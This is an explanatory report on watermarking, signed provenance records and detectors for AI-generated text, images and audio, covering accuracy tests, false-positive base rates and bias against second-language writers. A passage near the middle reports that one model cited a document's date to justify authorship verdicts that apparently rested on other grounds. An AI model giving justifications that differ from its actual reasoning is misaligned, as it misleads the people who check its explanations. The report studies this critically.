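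Detecting a mark is easier than reading the message it carries. After the most severe combinations of edits, SynthID-O's detector still found 98% of the marks, but the system read only 89% of the message bits correctly. Pictures with little texture are hard to mark invisibly, much as predictable text leaves little room for a watermark. Gowal and colleagues give pixel art, sparse drawings and logos in a few flat colours as examples, and suggest a provider may decide not to mark a nearly uniform image.

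### Marks in sound

Meta's AudioSeal uses the same approach for sound. According to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), a network generates a signal that the software adds to the waveform. The detector mainly checks whether a mark is present and where, though AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, mostly on speech, 99.7% of the bits survived MP3 compression at 128 kilobits a second, and the complete message survived in 97.8% of the recordings.

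Whether an audio watermark survives conversion depends partly on its frequency. AudioSeal's streaming version puts most of its signal between about 4 and 6 kHz. Converting a recording to an 8 kHz sampling rate, as in narrowband telephony, removes everything above 4 kHz, and the decoder then did no better than chance. The base version keeps most of its signal below 2 kHz, and 99.9% of its bits survived the same conversion.

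Newer kinds of compression are a bigger threat to audio watermarks. A neural codec turns sound into a compact code and then uses a network to rebuild the sound, which may not preserve a watermark too faint to hear. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that AudioSeal's detector found every mark after MP3 and AAC compression, but only 55% after one setting of the neural codec DAC and none after another codec, TiCodec.

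### Finished text has less room

Software can slightly alter the millions of pixel values in a picture without anyone noticing. Words can't be altered that subtly, so to mark a finished text, software has to change the words or insert characters that readers cannot see.

Early methods of watermarking finished text swapped synonyms or rearranged sentences. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, note that such edits typically hold one or two bits per sentence, so a 16-bit message, the size AudioSeal embeds in audio, would need 8 to 16 sentences. Swapping the synonyms again can destroy the mark.

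Fernandez and colleagues instead had a language model paraphrase the text, a chunk at a time, while a generator watermark influenced its choice of words. This produces a much stronger mark but changes the wording. In a passage from *A Christmas Carol*, the test gave a p-value of about 1 in 59,000, which is strong evidence of a mark. But the paraphrase turned Scrooge's joke that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about the ghost into "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun. A novelist could hardly accept such changes, nor could a lawyer whose contract depended on the exact words.

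Computer code is harder still to mark, because the rewritten program has to work. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrote programs at a very random setting, 71% of the results passed their tests, and the detector caught 29% of those at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With a 70-billion-parameter model at the same setting, 90% of the programs worked, but the detector caught practically none of them, because the larger model's probabilities for each next token were concentrated on fewer options.

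Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard includes a method for storing a signed record in plain text without changing the wording. It encodes the record as variation selectors, invisible characters that normally determine which form of the preceding character appears. These characters persist through copying and pasting, according to the description of *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* on the code library PyPI. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible byte value, so a 5,000-byte record would add at least 5,000 invisible characters, even to a short email.

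*Embedded metadata in plain text* (2026), a document on the Unicode Consortium's website, argues that this use of the characters violates the Unicode Standard's rules. The record is also easy to lose, because retyping the text drops the hidden characters and a simple filter can delete them without changing the visible text.

### What a signed record holds and how a checker reads it

Most image, audio and video files can hold a record alongside the content. *Content Credentials*, the C2PA coalition's technical specification, calls this record a manifest. After a company's generator makes a picture, the signing software writes a set of statements, called assertions, which might record what tool made the file and when. One assertion contains a hash of the picture. The software then puts the hashes of all the assertions into a document called the claim and signs it with the company's private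 key.

C2PA also sets out how to check the record:

1. The checking software finds the current manifest and its claim, and verifies the signature with the signer's public key.
2. It checks the time-stamp, which can show that the signer's certificate was still valid at the time of signing, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.
3. It compares the assertions with their hashes in the claim. If the picture incorporates earlier files, it checks their records as well.
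4. It computes the hash of the picture again and compares it with the one in the record.

The third step fails if someone has altered a statement in the record, and the fourth fails if someone has altered the picture. Even a record that passes every step may be false, because the signer could have lied about where the picture came from. C2PA therefore bases trust on the signer's identity.

The record is easy to lose because it sits in a separate part of the file from the picture. A social network that resizes or recompresses an upload creates a new file and may copy only the picture into it. Even if it copied the record too, the hash would no longer match the picture. A screenshot is a new image of whatever was on the screen, so it never had the record.

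Some platforms also ignore labels that reach them. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news media standards body IPTC, describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator. In the study, Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC explains that Meta had used one of IPTC's metadata labels, which the other platforms evidently weren't reading.

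### Pairing the record with a watermark

OpenAI puts both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark on its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata can carry more information, such as how someone created or edited a picture, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI has also marked audio since July 2026, but its help page lists only SynthID for that format. The page says that media formats differ in how they preserve provenance information, and that a check may find nothing if a clip is too short. When that happens, an audio file without a C2PA record has no other mark to check.

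The whole signed record is too large to fit in the watermark, although putting it there would be simpler. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) puts the smallest self-contained signed message at 768 bits, even when the message itself is empty. That is 48 times AudioSeal's capacity and three times Pixel Seal's. The image watermark ChunkySeal holds 1,024 bits, but Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered its complete message from only 3.5% of pictures after JPEG compression.

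A watermark can instead hold a short identifier for a copy of the record in an online repository. C2PA calls this a soft binding. If a picture has lost its metadata, the checker reads the identifier from the pixels and looks up the record. The watermark needs enough bits to give every file its own identifier. AudioSeal's 16 bits, for example, can distinguish only 65,536 recordings.

A fingerprint, a short code computed from the content's general appearance or sound, can also lead to the record. The checker compares this code with a database of known files. Kazempourradi and colleagues put marked pictures through 35 kinds of edit, and a watermark, a fingerprint or both identified 69% of the edited copies. The two methods can interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, the ISCC code, so much that 62% of the pictures no longer matched their originals. A provider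 that uses both would be wise to compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

### One tool for many models

Google chose to add its watermark, SynthID, after generation mainly so that it could use one system for all its current and future image generators. Marks made during generation depend on the particular model, so a company with many models might need a detector for each. The message in a SynthID watermark can identify which model made the picture. OpenAI also uses SynthID, so the same system covers another company's models.

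Adding a mark afterward also has no effect on the variety of the pictures, since the model has already made them, and checking for the mark doesn't require running a generator backwards. But the mark always changes the picture a little, whereas Gaussian Shading can keep each picture's starting noise statistically normal. Once marked pictures are in circulation, the provider also has to keep a detector that can read them, even after switching to a better watermark.

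Computing costs are unlikely to stop anyone from adding marks. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that marking 1,000 one-megapixel pictures with Pixel Seal costs about a quarter of a cent on a fully used rented processor. But somebody who controls the file before it spreads has to want the mark. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can skip the marking step, and someone making a fake has good reason to.

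## How detectors judge unmarked content

A content detector relies on differences between typical machine output and typical human output, because unmarked content contains no planted signal. For text, some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, and others learn the differences from labelled examples.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model mostly writes words that it rates as fairly likely, while people more often write something it would not have expected. The best judge of this would be the model that wrote the text, but outsiders seldom know which model that was. The detector therefore uses a stand-in, usually a small open-weight model. For each token, the stand-in computes the probability it would have given that token after everything before it. The detector then averages the surprise over all $N$ tokens:

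$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(d_i \mid d_1,\dots,d_{i-1})$$

A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of this average. If four tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average surprise would be 1.21 and the perplexity 3.4, as if the stand-in had given equal probability to 3.4 tokens each time.

Some human writing is predictable too. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the predictability of Czech texts, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. Texts by GPT-4o averaged 2.14 and human texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines, averaged 3.30, so a cutoff of 2.7 would separate nearly all of them. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, and the same cutoff would flag most of them as AI-generated.

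DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text with altered copies of itself. One model makes many copies, rewriting a few phrases in each, and another model, standing in for the suspected generator, computes the log probability of the original and of each copy. The detector then subtracts the copies' average from the original's score. Machine text tends to be near a local maximum in probability because the generator favoured likely words, so almost any change makes it less probable. Changes to human text tend to have a smaller and less consistent effect. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detectors of this kind work best when they compute probabilities with the model that wrote the text.

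Binoculars, a detector from 2024, uses two related models. The version in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) pairs Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct, which has had extra training to follow instructions. The detector divides the text's average surprise by the average surprise of one model's word choices to the other model in the same places. If somebody asks a chatbot for a poem about a plumber on Neptune, the words will be surprising to any model that has not seen the request, and might average 3.0. But in such a strange context another model's choices would be surprising too, averaging perhaps 3.6, which gives a ratio of 0.83. A person's writing about something ordinary might also average 3.0 where a model's choices would average only 2.7. That ratio is 1.11, so the second text looks more human, even though the two are equally surprising.

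The correction seems to prevent false alarms. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors at their default settings on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the four detectors that used simple token statistics flagged at least 99.8%. Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, flagged 25%, and Binoculars flagged almost none.

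A detector can avoid false alarms by rarely flagging anything. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two older open classifiers on scientific abstracts that AI had rewritten. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version.

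### Learning the difference from examples

Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own classifiers. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, and had a language model reduce each one to its key points and expand those into a new abstract. Because the human and machine versions covered the same research, a classifier could not succeed just by learning which subjects AI tends to write about.

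Next they converted curved quotation marks, long dashes and similar typography to plain forms, so that the classifier could not rely on those either. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to tell the two versions apart. They used 80% of the papers for training and the rest for testing, and kept both versions of each paper in the same set. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the human abstracts from about 31,000 other papers. Classifiers typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites when they were trained and tested on the same model version.

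Pangram, a commercial detector, also trains on human texts and closely matched AI counterparts. Its developers look for human texts that the classifier still mistakes for AI writing, generate AI versions of them, and retrain the classifier to make finer distinctions in such cases. Pangram divides a long document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into an overall label, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

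Accounts of how GPTZero works differ. The research group Epoch AI writes that it relies on perplexity and how much perplexity varies across a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a neural classifier trained on human and AI text. The product may well have changed over the years, and the company does not publish the model.

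A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human texts from the AI texts in its training data, which may have little to do with authorship. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier on their Czech corpus. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts similar to those it was trained on, but 80% of old thesis abstracts. Length can also mislead a classifier. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) notes that ChatGPT's answers tended to be longer than human answers to the same prompts, so classifiers tended to flag long human texts unless their training data corrected for length.

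By late 2026, simply asking a frontier model also gave good results. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single document and a fixed prompt, with no web access or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

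Unlike most detectors, these models can explain their answers, which gives a teacher or editor something to check, but the explanations need to be read critically. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before AI writing tools. On human texts that AI had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it used that argument. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than if they had run the same prompt twice. The model may therefore often have reached its verdict in some other way and cited the date only to justify it.

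### Traces in pictures, sound and video

Many image generators start with a small grid of values and enlarge it in stages. Each enlargement fills in new pixels by the same rule, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. People can't see this pattern, but a Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves of different widths, may show it as regular bright spots. Photographs have a different trace, because tiny flaws in a camera's sensor add much the same noise to every picture it takes, while generated pictures don't come from a real sensor.

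Another method uses the decoder that builds the final picture in a generator such as Stable Diffusion. The checker compresses a suspect picture, then expands it with that decoder. A picture the decoder produced tends to come out almost unchanged, while a photograph loses more fine detail. This method resembles measuring perplexity and also needs a suitable stand-in for the generator.

In synthetic speech, detectable traces often come from the vocoder, the network that turns a description of the sound into a waveform. In video, detectors can also check whether a face or object changes from frame to frame in ways that a real one would not.

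A classifier trained on real pictures and the output of many generators can learn such traces without anyone describing them. Developers usually blur, resize and compress the training pictures at random, because a social network's compression can wipe out the finest traces. They also need to save real and generated pictures in the same format. If only the photographs are JPEG files, the classifier may learn to recognise JPEG compression instead.

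Leading open detectors did far worse on material from the internet than on older benchmarks. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark that the non-profit TrueMedia.org and others published in 2025, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. On this material, the detectors' AUC, a measure of how well scores separate real from fake, was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the older benchmarks. In 2024 Srinivasan argued that pictures, sound and video should be easier to judge than text, because a realistic picture can contain imperfections too small to see, while in text "what you read is all there is". This is a good argument about how much evidence exists, but a detector still has to find that evidence in files from the internet.

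Commercial detectors and open detectors trained further on the new material did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts. The benchmark predates the generators of 2026. Its headline figures can't be compared directly with the results for text because they aren't reported as the share of fakes caught at a fixed false positive rate.

### What independent tests of text detectors found

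Outside researchers have tested commercial text detectors fairly often, though companies commonly help with access. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and matching passages from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The University of Chicago and a Google Cloud research programme funded the work, and the two economists declare no conflicts of interest. For each genre, they set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on the test material. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Real users could not tune a detector this way because they would not have the correct answers, so the results somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice.

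Epoch AI avoided this by using each detector's default verdict. It collected 495 passages by 99 well-known authors and had three models write 297 passages from short prompts and another 297 imitating those authors, after showing the models five samples of each author's work for the imitations. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested detection on research abstracts, with API access from Pangram. Their AI either polished an existing abstract or wrote a new one from the full article. Desai and colleagues pooled 24 public datasets. One member of their team works for Pangram Labs and another for Google DeepMind.

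| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% to 0.75%, by genre | 98% to 100%, by genre and model |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 93% to 100% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 100% from short prompts, 90% of imitations |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 99% from short prompts, 89% of imitations |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | Over 99% from short prompts, 82% of imitations |
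| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2 | 0 of 306 | 97% of new abstracts, 64% of polished ones |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | GPTZero | 0 of 306 | 84% of new abstracts, 38% of polished ones |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 20% to 94% of rewritten abstracts, by model |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 97% |

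A detector with a zero in the third column may still flag some human texts. When a test finds no errors in $n$ independent tries, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. That is 0.6% for 495 passages and 0.03% for 9,687 documents. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, which only rules out rates above roughly 1.5%. In a larger test, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. It missed more AI texts outside English, catching 71% of them.

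The last column varies much more, partly because "AI text" covers several things. Text that a model writes from scratch is easy to detect. A human abstract that a model has polished may keep much of the author's wording, and people disagree about whether a detector should flag it. Desai and colleagues' datasets count a text as AI prose even if a model changed only 2% of its words. Pangram requires more editing than that before it applies its "AI-assisted" label, so the researchers did not score Pangram on edited texts.

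Detectors can also disagree. The newspaper study, co-written by Pangram's Bradley Emi, ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, and GPTZero called 108 of them human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on only 10 of 500 articles that Pangram had called human. GPTZero was probably missing AI text here, as it did more often than Pangram in Karr and colleagues' test, but nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles.

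### When a new model arrives

Nakajima and Mizuno mainly tested how well a detector works on a model it was not trained on. They used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, and always set the false positive rate at 1%. For 20 of these versions, they could train a detector only on earlier versions from the same company. In 18 cases, the detector caught at least 85% of the new version's rewrites, with a median of 95%. In the other two, it caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

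A detector's accuracy can therefore hold for several generator releases and then drop suddenly, rather than declining gradually. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8. A generator's generation mattered more than the company that made it, and training on GPT-4o was enough to catch 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3.

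Vocabulary explains much of the pattern. The researchers compared how often each pair of versions used each word. The bigger the difference, the worse a detector trained on one version did on the other (rank correlation −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their closest predecessors. A screening office can easily check for this warning sign by comparing word frequencies as soon as it has some sample text from a new model.

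Retraining on everything does not fully solve the problem. When the researchers ran all 23 specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 12% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Pangram missed 6.5% of rewrites by GPT-5 but 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Muse-Glimmer was the last of the 23 versions to appear, in August 2026. Epoch AI had already tested the same release of Pangram in June, so the detector had probably never trained on Muse-Glimmer's text. The company retired that release at the end of September. A newer one may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but the same problem could return with the next unusual model. Desai and colleagues' more favourable result comes mostly from public datasets of older text.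 On 1,000 news articles published after every model's release, frontier models agreed with Pangram 93% to 98% of the time, but agreement can't reveal mistakes that they all make.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the texts it flags if few people use AI, for the same reason that a watermark test can. Suppose a school checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 10% of the essays are AI-made, the detector flags 900 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 1% are AI-made, it flags 90 AI essays and 99 human ones, so about 52% of its flags are wrong.

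In general, if a share $\pi$ of the essays is AI-made, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of flags that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + t\pi}$$

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the false positive rate. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram's rate was 1 in 5,000. At that rate, if 1% of essays were AI-made and the detector caught 90% of them, as before, only about 2% of flags would be wrong. But the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate goes up to 0.11%, and at that rate about 11% of flags would be wrong. The test also used edited scientific abstracts, so a school would be taking a risk in assuming that the result applies to teenagers' homework.

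OpenAI's own classifier shows how unreliable a detector's flags can be. OpenAI trained it on text from 34 language models and released it in January 2023, according to Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. By OpenAI's own figures, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In a school where 10% of essays were AI-made, about three in four flags would have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July, citing its low accuracy.

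Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that detectors often display results that are easy to misread, such as "98% AI-generated". A teacher will take that as a 98% chance that the student cheated, but it might be a raw score from the model or the share of sentences that look like AI. Even a true probability would depend on an assumption about how common AI essays are, and the detector can't determine that for a particular class.

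Where AI use is common, a much smaller share of a detector's flags are mistakes. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, with free access from the company. Among applicants from before ChatGPT, it wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8%. In 2025 it flagged 56% of applicants. If the false positive rate had not changed, at most 0.8% of all applicants in 2025 were wrongly flagged, or about 1.4% of those flagged. The university can learn a great deal from this about its applicants as a group, but a handful of those flagged could still be innocent.

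### Writers working in a second language

The most famous evidence against detectors is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell revisits, as do Al Ali and colleagues. The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.1% of the eighth-graders' essays. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

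The likely cause was predictable wording. Someone with a limited English vocabulary tends to use common words, which a stand-in model rates as likely. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%. When they had it simplify the word choices in the American essays, the detectors flagged more of those, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). This is strong evidence that the detectors of the time were reacting to vocabulary. The direct comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence, since they also differed in age and had written for different purposes.

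Later results suggest that the bias was specific to particular detectors rather than unavoidable. In Al Ali and colleagues' Czech essays, non-native writers were less predictable than native ones, with an average surprise of 3.48 against 3.19. Czech has complicated word endings, and misspelling them raises the surprise measured by the stand-in model more than a plain vocabulary lowers it. None of the three kinds of detector they tried, including a commercial one, showed a systematic bias against non-native writers. Isley and colleagues also found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those with English test scores, more often than others. But there were so few false flags in total that they could easily have missed a modest difference.

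Park and colleagues' work suggests the problem is not solved for every tool. They had two versions of 135,389 manuscripts, one by a non-native writer and one edited by a professional. The author and content were the same in both, so any change in the verdict came from the style. On the older manuscripts, editing cut the false positive rate of one open classifier, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The manuscripts and one of the three authors came from Wordvice, an editing company, and the test did not include commercial detectors. A writer judged by one of these open tools could reasonably worry, whatever the results for Pangram.

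Karr and colleagues suspect that detectors are also unfair to some academic fields. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. They link the higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which presumably used similar language. Greater use of AI in theology would explain the change more simply, though the data can't prove it.

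### Must detection fail as models improve?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection has a ceiling which falls as AI writing gets closer to human writing. Imagine two enormous lotteries over all possible texts, one giving the probability $P_M(x)$ that a machine writes the text $x$ and the other the probability $P_H(x)$ that a human does. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left| P_M(x) - P_H(x) \right|$$

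It is 0 if the lotteries are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. No detector, however clever, can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector can catch at most 11% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues express the same limit through AUC, the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human one:

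$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

At a distance of 0.1, this is about 0.6, not much better than guessing. The theorem is not in dispute, but the pessimistic conclusion also requires the distance to keep shrinking. As evidence of that, the paper offers estimates in which more advanced models came closer to human text.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit but reply that it applies to one sample at a time. Given $n$ independent samples from the same source, the distance between human and machine output, measured over all the samples together, approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance for a single sample, so halving that distance means collecting four times as many samples.

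Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a machine's posts and 45% of a person's, a distance of 0.1. One post is almost no evidence of who wrote it. Counting the phrase across 100 posts would catch about 38% of machine accounts at a 1% false positive rate, and counting it across about 320 posts would catch 90%. If the shares were 52.5% and 47.5%, catching 90% would take about 1,300 posts.

*Detecting AI-Generated Text* reports that joining unrelated posts by one author improves detection. This can help a platform, which may have hundreds of posts from a suspicious account, but a teacher often has only one essay. A longer essay gives more evidence, though its sentences are not independent samples because they share a writer and a topic.

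More text also can't correct a detector's inaccurate model of human writing. Schnell stresses that there is no single human pattern of word choice, because a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. If a detector wasn't trained on writing like a particular student's, checking ten of the student's essays may only make it more confident in the same mistake.

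AI writing has become far more capable since 2023, but so far the best detectors have still become more accurate. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram's miss rate was not significantly related to a model's release date, and GPT-5 was the easiest of the 23 versions to catch. One probable reason is that companies train their chatbots to give answers people like, rather than to write as variedly as people do. But users can ask for writing that is closer to a human's. In Epoch AI's test, providing five samples of an author's work raised the share of AI passages that the detectors missed from 1% or less to between 10% and 18%, and to between 24% and 29% for scientific writing.

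## What each approach must know about the model

To watermark text during generation, a company has to control the step that draws each token. A customer who receives finished text from somebody else's model can't do this, and a provider whose model runs on another company's computers can do it only if the software there applies the mark. Anthropic lists its newer Claude models as carrying the text watermark on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own.

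Checking a text for a watermark requires knowing less about the model than adding one does. The detector needs the key, the scoring rule and the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Each seed depends on the last few tokens, so a tokenizer that treats "overcast" as one token and another that splits it into "over" and "cast" produce different seeds for the next few words. A detector with the wrong tokenizer would therefore compare the text with the wrong pattern. But the detector usually doesn't have to run the model, so a check takes little computation, and a provider can switch to a new model without changing the detector as long as the tokenizer stays the same. Exceptions to this include TextSeal's optional second model and image watermarks in the starting noise.

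A content detector needs nothing from the provider, but it relies on an estimate of what AI-generated text or images look like. That estimate comes from a stand-in model or from samples of earlier models' output, and it can go out of date, as it did when Meta's Muse-Glimmer appeared.

### Who holds the key

With an ordinary text watermark, the provider uses the same key to mark text and to check it. Anyone who holds the key could use it to mark text from a different model, and that text would pass as the provider's. A newspaper given the key to check articles on its own, for example, could also forge the mark. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep the key and run the test themselves.

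The checker then has to send the text to the provider, which may be awkward if it is a student's essay or a confidential report. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that the provider also calibrates the detector, decides who may use it and settles disputes about it. Someone whose writing the detector wrongly flags can challenge the finding only through the provider.

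Mistral picks keys at random for each request, but a company could instead give each customer a different key. It could then identify the account that produced a text by checking which key matches its watermark, even though the text would contain no name or account number.

Tracing of this kind would need longer passages than ordinary detection. If a company checked an unmarked passage against a million customers' keys, a test with a one-in-a-million error rate would produce one false match on average. To keep the risk of any false match near 1%, the company would need a threshold that unmarked text passes only once in 100 million tries. Assuming scores follow bell curves, catching 80% of marked passages at that threshold takes about four times as much text as at a 1% false positive rate. If the ordinary test needed 200 tokens, tracing would need about 800, or roughly 600 words.

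Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. Nemecek and colleagues reply that nobody outside the company can confirm this, because no external test can distinguish one shared key from a separate key for each customer. That may be slightly too strong, because a fixed key biases the model's choices in the same way whenever the same few words come before. A person with two accounts could send both the same request many thousands of times and compare the biases. Different biases would suggest different keys, but a company that changes keys at random for reasons unrelated to identifying customers might produce much the same result. Matching biases in two accounts would prove little about other accounts. Settling the question would require access to the company's key records.

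### What outsiders can test

After Anthropic's August 2026 announcement set off a public argument, Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University collected users' and companies' claims about text watermarks and sorted them into three classes. Anyone can test some of the claims with public tools, others can be tested only with the provider's cooperation, and a few can't be settled until new institutions exist. Many claims fall into two classes because testing the published method does not test the product built on it. The table lists the main claims.

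| Claim | Who made it | What would settle it | Who could do that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mark adds no hidden characters and no extra tokens | Anthropic | Inspecting the characters and counting the tokens | Anyone, on the product itself |
| The mark makes answers worse, or has no practical effect on them | Users said the former, Google and Anthropic the latter | Answers from the same model with and without the mark | Anyone for the published method, the provider for the product |
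| The mark is easy to remove, or impossible to remove | Different users | A standard set of edits, run against the detector | Anyone for the published method, the provider for the product |
| Human writing that the model has edited can carry the mark | Anthropic, as a limitation | The detector's results on such writing | The provider, or anyone with a detector that reports scores |
| Even a low error rate means many wrong flags at scale | OpenAI, in 2024 | The detector's calibration and its error rates on real traffic | The provider, together with an independent body |
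| The mark secretly identifies users, or carries no identifying information | Users said the former, Anthropic the latter | An audit of how the company assigns its keys | An accredited auditor, which does not exist yet |

The claim about hidden characters and extra tokens is the only one in the table that outsiders could check fully on Claude itself, and their checks supported Anthropic's account. Evidence about the published method contradicts both extreme positions on removal, because the mark mostly survives light editing but a full rewrite removes it.

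Outsiders lack basic facts about the other claims. When Nemecek and colleagues wrote, no provider had published how it calibrated its detector or how often the detector was wrong on real traffic. Anthropic had named its method but not the strength at which it ran. OpenAI has since published some detection rates, but it measured them itself, and they assume a 1% target for false positives rather than a measured rate.

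Outsiders also don't know whether a company uses an entropy cut-off, which switches the watermark off wherever the model has little choice. A company might well want one, to avoid any risk of breaking code. Anthropic writes that where only one word will do, "the watermark isn't applied". That could describe a deliberate cut-off, or just mean that a nearly certain token gets chosen whatever the key is. Outsiders can't tell which, or how much of Claude's output goes unmarked as a result. A regulator would want to know, because the EU's rules make no exception for code.

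### A test of the published method

Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text because nobody outside Anthropic could switch Claude's watermark off. They ran it on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in the setting that preserves the model's word probabilities on average. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it but with the same random seed, and once without it and with a different seed. The third answer is a useful control because a new seed alone changes the answer, and that difference could easily be mistaken for an effect of the watermark.

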